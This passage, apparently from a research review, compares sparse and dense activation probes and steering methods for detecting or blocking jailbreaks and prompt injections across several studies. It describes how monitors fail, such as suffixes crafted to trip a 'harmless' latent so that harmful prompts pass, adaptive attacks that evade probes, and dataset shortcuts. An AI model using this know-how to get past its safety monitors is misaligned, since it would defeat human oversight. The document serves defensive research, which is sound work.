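When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, the models generally complied more often with harmful instructions and accepted more false premises. The researchers think the neurons represent a general tendency to comply. If so, the neurons might also be active during a jailbreak, but amplifying them doesn't test whether reading them would reveal an attack.

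*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also notes that the original study tested whether the classifier transferred, but not whether other datasets would yield the same neurons. If the signal is redundant, a probe could transfer well even if each dataset yielded a different set. Good transfer would then be weak evidence that these particular neurons are *the* hallucination neurons.

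### Rules over a few named signals

A monitor can also be sparse by basing its decisions on a few concepts. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses logical rules to combine "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or asking someone to click a link. For example, a rule against phishing flags a conversation only if the model is creating content and that content tells someone to click a link, grant access or give personal information.

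To train the detector for an element, the researchers collect hundreds of short sentences that illustrate it. They ask the model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and record its activations as it writes. The detector reads the full attention outputs from several neighbouring layers. Only the rules are sparse, so *GAVEL* provides little evidence about whether reading fewer activations helps.

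The classifier also offers a way to deal with new scams that combine familiar elements, because a developer can write a rule for the new combination without retraining anything. The classifier learns from examples of one element at a time, but 54% of the malicious dialogues it detected included tokens with several elements active. It can therefore recognise at least some combinations that it never saw in training, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect linear probes to struggle with. However, someone has to think of the rule, and a scam that depends on an element missing from the list could get through.

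The rules can also cause false alarms, because an element counts as present if the classifier detects it at *any* token in the window, which in most of the experiments was the whole conversation. Suppose the classifier wrongly detects an element at one harmless token in 1,000, and these errors are independent. A 1,000-token conversation then has a 63% chance of at least one false detection, and a rule that requires two such elements would fire on 40% of harmless conversations. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower these numbers. Rozenfeld's team notes that shorter windows may work better in some contexts.

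### Relying on a few tokens

Relying on one token can be a problem for ordinary probes too. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over tokens can hide an attack, while taking the maximum causes more false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) looks for a method between these two. Its probes monitor conversations about chemical and biological weapons as the model writes. Harmless conversations between scientists contain many of the same technical terms, so a probe that reacts strongly to a few words raises false alarms.

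The probe gives every token a score, then averages the scores over each run of 16 consecutive tokens. An earlier method from Anthropic combined these windows in training by giving much more weight to the highest-scoring ones. He and colleagues instead take the plain average of the K highest windows:

z = (1/K) · (sum of the K highest window scores)

With K = 1 this is the maximum, and with K equal to the number of windows it is the mean over all windows. They used K = 8 and added a penalty for uneven window scores within a harmless conversation, which discourages isolated spikes.

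On the biological test sets, the new method caught 35.55% more harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate than strong earlier probes of the same kind. AUROC also rose from an already high 0.974. On the chemical test sets, the researchers tested the two changes separately, using a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the top eight windows raised this score from 78.9% to 81.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 81.7%. These gains are much smaller than 35.55%, and the new method's results varied by almost three percentage points between runs, but the other two models improved by similar amounts.

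The eight highest-scoring windows can all depend on one extreme token, because the windows overlap and the token raises the score of all 16 that contain it. Averaging the eight therefore doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. The penalty on harmless conversations may be important for this reason, even though its measured effect was small.

The method helped less on McKenzie and colleagues' dataset of high-stakes conversations. It beat the earlier Anthropic method by at most about one percentage point and trailed the best of the other probes by up to 1.4 points. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons data, so there is less evidence to accumulate. The method still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe.

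These probes are dense in every other respect. The Llama version has about 262,000 weights and reads activations from all the layers, although Anthropic has separately tested probes that read fewer. The Llama probe still generalised well to text written in ciphers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to understand five ciphers, then applied the original probe without retraining it. Its AUROC on the enciphered text was about 0.99, compared with 0.999 on ordinary text. Before the fine-tuning, its AUROC on the enciphered text was around 0.6, presumably because the model couldn't understand the ciphers. The harmful content stayed the same, so this is easier than detecting a new kind of attack, but it shows that a probe with hundreds of thousands of weights can still work on text whose surface form differs from its training data.

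On the chemical data, probes that read MLP outputs scored 7–12 percentage points higher than probes that read the residual stream. In the tool-use comparisons, the sparse probes read MLP neurons and the dense ones read the residual stream, so some of the sparse probes' advantage might come from reading MLPs rather than from reading fewer activations.

### When a few activations are enough

The results from tool use and prompt injection show that a monitor sometimes needs only a few activations to detect the kinds of failure in its training data. None of these experiments directly tested whether a sparse probe catches more unseen attacks than a dense probe trained on the same data, which would have to be true for the hypothesis to hold.

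Redundancy could even make sparse probes less reliable on new attacks. For example, ten neurons might each separate attacks from harmless prompts by two standard deviations, with independent noise. A probe that reads one of them has an AUROC of 0.92, which may look good enough. If a new attack doesn't activate five of the ten, a probe that reads all ten with equal weights still has an AUROC of 0.99, but a probe that reads only one has an even chance of reading a neuron that doesn't respond to the attack. The sparse probe does better only in something like the compact-signal case, where most of the neurons respond to shortcuts and the one it reads doesn't.

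## Tests on jailbreaks left out of training

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each compared classifiers on SAE latents with dense probes on misuse that the training data didn't cover. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind left whole jailbreaks out of the training data, while the Anthropic team tested bioweapons classifiers on translated and encoded prompts. A group mostly at Apple later used SAE latents to stop jailbreaks from working rather than to detect them.

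### The DeepMind experiment

Smith and colleagues wanted to test whether SAEs were useful in practice, having worked on them extensively. They chose a task where they thought sparse SAE probes might have an advantage by learning fewer shortcuts, and published their results in March 2025.

The task was to detect harmful intent, meaning that the user asks the model to do or enable something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. The table shows how the researchers divided their data.

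| | Training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests), Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | AIM, a TV-show role-play, a "cocky genius" role-play, a suffix found by GCG | Evil Confidant, a "Google" prompt from a collection by Pliny |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words, ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals, list synonyms |

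The harmless rewrites keep the text of the original prompt but ask for something innocuous, such as its word count. A probe that responds only to dangerous words would wrongly flag these rewrites. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training data, which made the test harder. The final dataset has 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples.

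The probes read layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, but reading only the token that ends the user's message did about as well. Smith and colleagues think the model may gather information about harm at that token, which would explain why pooling mattered less here than in other studies.

They tried sparse probes with 1 to 50 latents, choosing the latents either by the difference of class means or by fitting a probe with an L1 penalty and then refitting it without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

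### Dense probes transferred better

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Probes using a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Five latents closed most of the gap, and with about 20 the sparse probes fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on the validation data. But they did distinctly worse on the OOD data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

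The researchers wondered whether their SAEs were responsible for the gap to the dense probe. The original SAEs were trained on text formatted as user prompts, but not on the model's own conversations, so they might have missed features specific to chat. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data each did about as well. The researchers found it curious that these variations made so little difference, and suggest that the setup may have been too noisy to show one.

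Another experiment helps separate the effect of reading few latents from the effect of using an SAE. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of each activation vector. This probe can put weight on every coordinate, so it isn't sparse, but it can only use information that the SAE preserved. The table shows how much worse it did than a probe trained on the original activations.

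| SAE | Training | Validation | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the performance loss was about 27 times larger on OOD data than on validation data. If these are differences in AUROC, the probe fell from 0.999 to about 0.95 on new attacks, even with no limit on how many inputs it could read. Much of the sparse probes' poor performance may therefore come from information the SAE discards, so we can't attribute all of it to sparsity. Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations, including that harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts.

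It also shows that validation results can be misleading. A developer who saw a validation loss of 0.0018 would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the SAE preserved nearly everything that mattered.

### Was the test too easy?

The dense probe scored within 0.001 of the maximum, so the best a sparse probe could do was roughly tie with it. A sparse probe might have done better on a harder test, although it's not obvious why a probe that loses on moderately new attacks would win on very new ones.

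The difference between 0.999 and 0.95 still matters. If a monitor misses an attack at a 1% false-positive rate, at least 1% of harmless prompts must score higher than that attack. Each missed attack therefore contributes at least 0.01 to the shortfall in AUROC, and an AUROC of 0.999 means that the monitor misses at most 10% of attacks at this rate. An AUROC of 0.95 gives no such guarantee. (This assumes the developer sets the threshold on the same kind of data.)

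The OOD set's 3,850 examples also covered only two held-out jailbreaks and two held-out harmless rewrites. Even if sparse probes were better on half of all jailbreaks, dense probes would have a one in four chance of being better on both of two jailbreaks picked at random. One of the two held-out jailbreaks resembles an attack in the training data, since AIM and Evil Confidant both ask the model to play an unscrupulous character.

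Smith and colleagues describe adding jailbreaks to the harmful prompts but not to the harmless ones. A probe could therefore identify some harmful prompts by the style of the jailbreak, whatever the request inside it.

Prompt-injection detection has a similar problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed that a classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 in the standard evaluation using only the text's length and position in the conversation. Standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like injections. Adding such texts to the training data cut this to 3–16% in familiar applications. The harmless rewrites in the DeepMind data partly serve the same purpose, because they prevent a probe from relying on dangerous words alone, but they don't include harmless requests wrapped in a jailbreak.

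The label has limits too. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a score can detect harmful intent well and yet rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. This hardly matters when a probe detects almost everything, as the dense one did. For a sparse probe that misses some attacks, it would be useful to know whether the missed attacks are the ones that succeed.

Adaptive attacks can be much harder to catch. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

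### Who benefited from the cleaned data?

Before training the probes, the researchers used SAE latents to remove formatting shortcuts from the data, such as prompts ending in brackets. They acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe might otherwise have learned these shortcuts and generalised less well.

This is a good argument for using SAEs to check datasets, but a weaker one for sparse probes. The sparse probes also benefited from the cleaning, because without it they could have relied on the question-mark latent. A developer may not need an SAE to clean the data, either. Kantamneni and colleagues found shortcuts about as well by running a dense probe over ordinary text and looking at the passages that scored highest.

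### Would it be fairer to choose latents by hand?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions about SAEs. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, which would have a human-understandable latent for everything the model represents, sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment instead tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He said this might have been true, though the arguments for it were somewhat weak, and he considered the negative result valuable.

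Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study, replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a sparse probe that was slightly worse, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not captured the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model or because the SAEs were poor. He said this experiment was one of several reasons he had become less optimistic about SAEs.

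This disagreement matters less than it might seem to someone choosing a monitor. Both sides agree that the result counts against Marks's version of the claim, which is nearly the same as the hypothesis that sparse monitors generalise better.

Marks says a fairer test would have people choose which latents to allow or forbid, instead of leaving the choice to a penalty. He had done something similar in a task using biographies, where gender was a shortcut. Once the researchers knew about the shortcut, they could delete the latents related to gender, even without labelled examples that separated gender from the concept they wanted. But simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder shortcuts.

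One commenter doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since a developer willing to put that much effort into interpreting latents could collect better data instead. I think this is a reasonable objection for known shortcuts, such as email formatting. It's less convincing when the developer can't easily collect the missing examples, as may be true of attacks nobody has invented yet. In that case, though, it would also be hard to say which latents to keep.

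The closest existing test is probably by Kantamneni and colleagues, who had language models rank latents by relevance instead of people. The gains were small, and none of their tasks involved attacks.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In October 2024, a few months before the DeepMind study, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments described at a lab meeting, so I wouldn't put much weight on small differences in their results.

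The researchers trained logistic classifiers on synthetic data to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Some classifiers read SAE latents from the middle layer and used an L1 penalty, while others read the raw activations from that layer and used an L2 penalty. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty on held-out examples from the training source, then tested the classifiers on other synthetic datasets and on one called "human". They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had about a million latents. They included extra biology text when training the SAEs.

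The SAE classifiers did about as well as the raw ones, or slightly better, on the synthetic data, but only if they took each latent's maximum over the prompt (max pooling). On the "human" data, reading only the last token worked better for the small model, and raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suggest that max pooling may have caused overfitting to the synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues later traced much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes to pooling.

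The best result for the hypothesis came from a dataset that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw classifier 0.90, a larger gap than on the original version. The raw classifier also labelled a harmless question about pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message shorthand, while the SAE classifier's label stayed the same.

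This conflicts with the later studies in which a change of language hurt SAE probes in particular. One possible reason is that the Anthropic classifier could use many latents at once, so it didn't depend on any single one working in Korean. The extra biology text may also have helped. The two classifiers differed in their inputs as well as their penalties, so we can't tell whether sparse weights were responsible. The experiment also changed only the form of the requests, not their content, which makes it an easier test than a new jailbreak.

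In the same study, a sparsity penalty failed to exclude a shortcut. One of the most important latents in the SAE classifier responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. The classifier treated this latent as a sign that the prompt was harmless, which was true in the synthetic data. The researchers wrote three suffixes that strongly activated the latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts from the training set. Both classifiers then labelled almost all 900 prompts as harmless.

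So the L1 penalty hadn't protected the SAE classifier, and the dense classifier had learned the same shortcut. The advantage of the SAE latents was that people could read them and find the problem. Suffixes based on the dense classifier's largest weights, which mostly thanked the model for its help, didn't fool either classifier very often. An attacker with the same access could also use the latents to find the shortcut.

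Deleting the latent and retraining made the classifier worse on several of the synthetic test sets and left it about the same on the "human" data. The synthetic sets evidently shared the shortcut, so using it had raised the classifier's scores on them. Testing a classifier on new data therefore doesn't always reveal its shortcuts.

The team also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input. A tree of depth five can read at most 31 inputs in total. Trees on SAE latents beat trees on raw activations, though both did worse than the logistic classifiers. So latents seem better for a monitor that can read only a few numbers, but this result doesn't show that a monitor should read only a few.

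*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports results closer to the expected pattern, but for attacks on images rather than text. Its detector is built for vision-language models, which process both images and text. On familiar medical data, the detector did slightly worse than a dense baseline, which the paper attributes to sparse latents being less expressive where overfitting helps. The baseline methods had serious difficulty generalising to images from another domain. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because adversarial changes to an image are quite different from a role-play prompt.

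### Steering with sparse features

The strongest result in favour of sparse features comes from steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents CC-Delta, a steering method that aims to make a jailbroken model refuse again.

CC-Delta starts from pairs of prompts, where one is a plain harmful request and the other is the same request inside a jailbreak. For each pair i, it computes

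d⁽ⁱ⁾ = (mean latents on the plain request) − (mean latents on the same words inside the jailbreak)

The comparison uses only the words of the request, so it doesn't directly include the jailbreak's own text. The researchers discard latents that change in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect a shared template. They then keep latents whose change is consistent enough to pass a statistical test, rank them by the size of their typical change relative to its spread, and select the top n. While the model runs, CC-Delta multiplies the average difference for each selected latent by a chosen strength and adds the result to that latent at each token. This pushes the activations back towards those of the plain request, which the model would usually refuse.

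The main comparison was with a dense method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between the two kinds of prompt directly to the activations. The researchers trained both methods on five jailbreaks that wrap a request in a template. They held out a sixth template and six attacks that rewrite the request, for instance by splitting up sensitive words or appealing to authority. They also used PAIR, an adaptive attack in which another language model revises the prompt over up to 20 turns based on the target's answers.

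CC-Delta had a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than CAA on the held-out attacks in all four models. The next table gives the results against PAIR. A safety score of 1 means the attacks obtained nothing harmful. For each method, the researchers chose the safest settings that didn't lower knowledge, instruction-following or fluency by more than a given limit.

| Model | No defence | CAA, limit 0.10 | CC-Delta, limit 0.10 | CAA, limit 0.25 | CC-Delta, limit 0.25 |
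|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.220 | 0.244 | 0.296 | 0.484 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.194 | 0.218 | 0.252 | 0.224 | 0.341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.183 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.173 | 0.211 | 0.364 | 0.275 | 0.629 |

CC-Delta is ahead everywhere, although most attacks still succeed to some degree at the stricter limit. Some of its lead may come from having two settings to adjust, the number of latents and the strength, while CAA has only the strength. With two settings, there are more combinations to try and so more chances that one falls just inside the limit.

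The results for Gemma 2 9B are especially useful for comparison because the DeepMind experiment used the same model and both teams worked at layer 20. The dense method did better than CC-Delta on the jailbreaks used in training, but worse on the held-out ones. This is what the hypothesis predicts, and the reverse of what Smith and colleagues found for detection.

The benefit seems to need both SAE latents and a careful way of choosing them. In Llama, the researchers tried comparing whole prompts instead of only the matching words, and separately tried ranking latents by the size of the change without the statistical test. Each made the trade-off worse, and doing both made the model safe but nearly useless. When CAA, the dense method, compared only the matching words, it stopped improving safety at all. None of the detection experiments chose latents by comparing matching words and applying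 the statistical test.

CC-Delta is also less sparse than it sounds. It typically needs tens to hundreds of latents, and because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, the intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations. That vector can be nonzero in every coordinate. CAA also adds one fixed vector, but in a different direction, and the SAE helped find a direction that works on more attacks.

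### Why steering results don't carry over to detection

A monitor has to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, but CC-Delta adds the same vector whatever the prompt is, so it has no false-positive rate. Its errors instead make the model less useful. The main drawback was that models followed instructions less well.

CC-Delta also chooses its latents by comparing plain harmful requests with jailbroken ones, without using harmless prompts. A monitor should flag both kinds of request, and a latent that distinguishes them very well can still be useless for distinguishing either from an ordinary email.

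The latents selected in Llama suggest that this problem is real. All of the top 25 were less active inside the jailbreak than in the plain request, and only six were active on any of the jailbroken training prompts. So the jailbreaks seem to work largely by suppressing features. A monitor using these latents would have to detect jailbreaks from low activations, but SAE latents are zero on most inputs, so low values on all 25 could also come from a harmless, unrelated prompt.

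The latents were also hard to interpret. The top one responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, the second has no discernible pattern, and the third responds to stories about musicians, many of which mention danger or harm. Someone choosing by hand the latents that looked relevant to jailbreaks would probably have rejected some of the ones that worked.

In one case, losing information may help steering but hurt detection. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced activations with their SAE approximations while models ran, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks by up to a factor of five. Sparser SAEs gave more protection. Saiyed and colleagues think that forcing activations through a few latents disrupts the patterns that optimised attacks exploit. Assogba and colleagues, however, found no consistent relationship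 with sparsity when they tried CC-Delta on 13 SAEs. In the DeepMind experiment, the same kind of approximation removed information that a probe needed to recognise new jailbreaks.

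## Tests on whole datasets left out of training

Leaving one type of attack out of training is an easier test than it may seem, because the rest of its dataset usually stays in. Mosscap, for example, consists entirely of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Every attempt starts with the same system prompt, which gives the model the password and forbids it to reveal it. If a developer leaves out the attempts that ask for the password backwards, a monitor can still catch all of them by recognising the system prompt, which appears in the training data only in attacks.

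Attacks of different types can also share wording. In the transfer test by Qin and colleagues, all six types of injection ended with the same sentence.

Leaving out the whole dataset removes such clues unless another dataset shares them. Fomin applied this leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test to attack monitors and found that ordinary tests had considerably overstated their performance.

### The LODO experiment

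Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. One small dataset, Gandalf, uses the same system prompt as Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two, leaving 17. For each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the other 16 and used it to score the prompts in the one left out. Fomin compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation, which split the same data into five random parts.

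The main probes were dense logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. They read the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the user's message. The table gives their AUROC and the gap that Fomin reports, in points of 0.01. (For Qwen-3.5-2B, the two AUROCs differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported 16.5.)

| Model | Cross-validation | LODO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
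| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation does not show that the probes for the two Qwen models are worse than the probe for Llama. On new datasets, the probe for the smaller Qwen model ranks nearly twice as many pairs of prompts in the wrong order as the Llama probe does.

The drop varies a lot between datasets. On jayavibhav, which is half attacks, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when other jayavibhav prompts were left out of its training data. On safeguard, another mixed dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless prompts make shortcuts especially easy, but they don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both.

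Results on one model are also a poor guide to results on another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are instructions hidden in tool output, while the probe for the smaller Qwen model caught none.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeats the LODO test on Llama with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and several probe designs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25–0.30 across the datasets left out, compared with about 0.01 across the parts of a random split. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was left out than on which probe was used. This is a reason for caution about experiments with few held-out attacks, such as the DeepMind comparison, which held out two jailbreaks.

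### How bad is an AUROC of 0.912?

Some of the drop in AUROC may come from Fomin's pooling of scores from 17 different probes to calculate the LODO figure. The pooled AUROC often compares an attack scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If one probe gives higher scores overall, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

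But the probes also made real ranking errors. Within single mixed datasets, where one probe scored every example, AUROC ranged from 0.994 on safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA, which contains injections in emails, code and tables.

Fomin also measured the share of attacks the Llama probe caught with a 3% false-positive rate on the harmless datasets. It caught 64% of plain harmful requests, 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of indirect injections in text. At a stricter 0.4% rate, it caught 46%, 20% and 21% respectively. These are weak results for a probe that looked almost perfect in cross-validation, but at the 3% rate it caught about twice as many jailbreaks and injections as Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta. Llama Guard caught 97% of the harmful requests, 29% of the jailbreaks and 27% of the injections at that rate.

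LODO can still be too easy when two datasets resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so a monitor tested on one can still train on similar examples from the other. Leaving out both at once reduced accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out both jailbreak datasets reduced accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%.

### Raw activations against SAE latents

Fomin also trained probes on SAE latents. On Llama, these had a pooled AUROC of 0.838, well below the 0.912 of the probe on raw activations. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the raw-activation probe.

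Both results compare probes on SAE latents with probes on raw activations, and neither tests whether a monitor should read fewer values. The SAE probe used an L2 penalty on all 131,072 latents, so its weights were not sparse. It has 32 times as many weights as the raw probe on Llama, which has 4,096 inputs, and more weights than the whole collection has prompts. Only about 47 latents are active at a typical token, but a different set can be active on the next prompt.

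Even as a comparison of coordinates, the Llama result is less clear than the two AUROCs make it look. The SAE probe was the more accurate probe on 9 of the 17 datasets. The table shows accuracy on some of the larger datasets.

| Dataset left out | Raw | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79.4% | 65.2% |
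| LLMail (injections in emails) | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8% | 74.5% |

BIPIA is the largest dataset and accounts for about 70% of the overall difference in accuracy. Without it, the raw probe would lead by only about 2.4 points.

The raw probe read layer 31 and the SAE probe read layer 27, but this doesn't explain the result on BIPIA, because a raw probe at layer 27 still got 59.9%. At layer 25 a raw probe got only 14.2%, so the signal for these injections seems easy to lose. An SAE that reproduces the activations imperfectly might lose it too, as seems to have happened with new jailbreaks in the DeepMind experiment.

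The SAE probe's lead on Gemma may come more from the threshold than from better ranking of prompts. Gemma's raw probe had a slightly higher AUROC than Llama's (0.920 against 0.912), yet its accuracy was more than 13 points lower. It apparently ranked prompts well but put many on the wrong side of the threshold. A developer has to set the threshold in advance, so an SAE probe that avoids this problem has a real advantage. But the developer might get the same benefit by choosing a better threshold for the raw probe.

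In a partial test on Llama-3.3-70B, the raw probe was slightly more accurate than the SAE probe at the same layer (83.0% against 81.2%). But the SAE probe caught every InjecAgent attack while the raw probe caught only 28.7%, so SAE latents can be much better for detecting particular attacks.

Another result fits the idea that more flexible probes overfit more. A small neural network trained on Llama's raw activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, about the same as the SAE probe's. It had far more weights than the linear probe and could have learned everything the linear probe did. But its average accuracy was only 1.7 points below the linear probe's, so this isn't strong evidence.

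### Coefficient retention

The simplest way to find out whether a probe depends on one dataset is to remove that dataset and see which weights change. Fomin turned this into a score for each latent, called coefficient retention:

r_j = min over i of [w_j(without dataset i) / w_j]

Here w_j is latent j's weight when the probe is trained on all the datasets, and w_j(without dataset i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a latent's full weight is 2.0, and its weight is 1.9 without Enron, 2.1 without WildJailbreak and 0.06 without jayavibhav. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03. If no other dataset gives a lower ratio, r_j is 0.03, which means nearly all of the latent's weight depends on jayavibhav. A negative ratio means the weight changes sign, so a latent that was evidence of an attack becomes evidence of a harmless prompt.

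Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if r_j is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Some of these shortcuts would be hard to spot in other ways because they looked like good attack detectors. Six of the 14 on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts. One of these six had a retention of 0.03 when jayavibhav was left out, as in the invented example.

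However, low retention doesn't prove that a latent is a shortcut. Password extraction is a real attack, and Mosscap supplies nearly all the examples of it, so a latent that correctly responds to attempts to extract a password would probably lose most of its weight without Mosscap. Six of the 14 low-retention latents depended on Mosscap, and we can't tell from the score whether they respond to the attack or to the fixed system prompt.

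The retention results also weakly support using fewer latents. On Llama, 25% of the top 20 latents were shortcuts, compared with 43% of the top 200. A probe restricted to the latents with the largest weights would therefore contain a smaller proportion of shortcuts. But those weights come from a probe fitted on all the latents, and refitting on only 20 would change them. Each remaining shortcut would also have fewer other latents to offset it.

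### Removing shortcuts barely helped

If shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should narrow it. But when Fomin removed the 14 shortcut latents from the Llama probe, mean AUROC on the mixed datasets barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other latents carry much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcut latents cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall LODO performance in percentage points.

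| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/(size of their dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(size of their dataset) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut latents to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

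None comes close to closing a gap of eight points or more. Adversarial training also gave unstable results from one run to the next.

Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset lowered performance, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points, so the loss came from these particular directions. Removing them raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. These directions evidently also carry information about attacks, so removing them helps with some attacks and hurts with others.

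This is a problem for any method that tries to discard the shortcuts and keep the signal, including a sparse probe. SAE latents don't seem to separate the two well either. A classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from its latents 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% from the raw activations and 5.6% by guessing. But none of the seven remedies limited the probe to a few activations or latents, so the experiment doesn't rule out that this would help.

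### What dense probes had learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what dense probes respond to. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 examples from each, using activations from the last token at the last layer. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

The probes mostly failed on harmful datasets left out of training. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on ordinary instructions and a set of forbidden questions caught 15.2% of the requests in AdvBench. It caught 41.7% when a different harmful dataset replaced the forbidden questions in training. The worst result came from a Gemma-3-27B probe, which caught none of the requests in HarmBench.

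These probes had far less varied training data than Fomin's. Fomin trained a probe on the same Llama model using every dataset except AdvBench, 16 in all, and it caught 90.8% of AdvBench. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that varied training data helps a lot. Much of the benefit may come from having one similar dataset, since accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench together fell to 44.6% when both were left out of training.

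Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases to see whether a classifier could do well on the original tests without a language model's activations. These classifiers reached 84–100% accuracy on familiar data, mostly above 95%, so a classifier can score highly on familiar data without understanding harm. The result doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

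In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded them, the share the probes correctly accepted rose from 21–37% to 83–100% across three models and two datasets. The probes evidently responded to how the requests were phrased.

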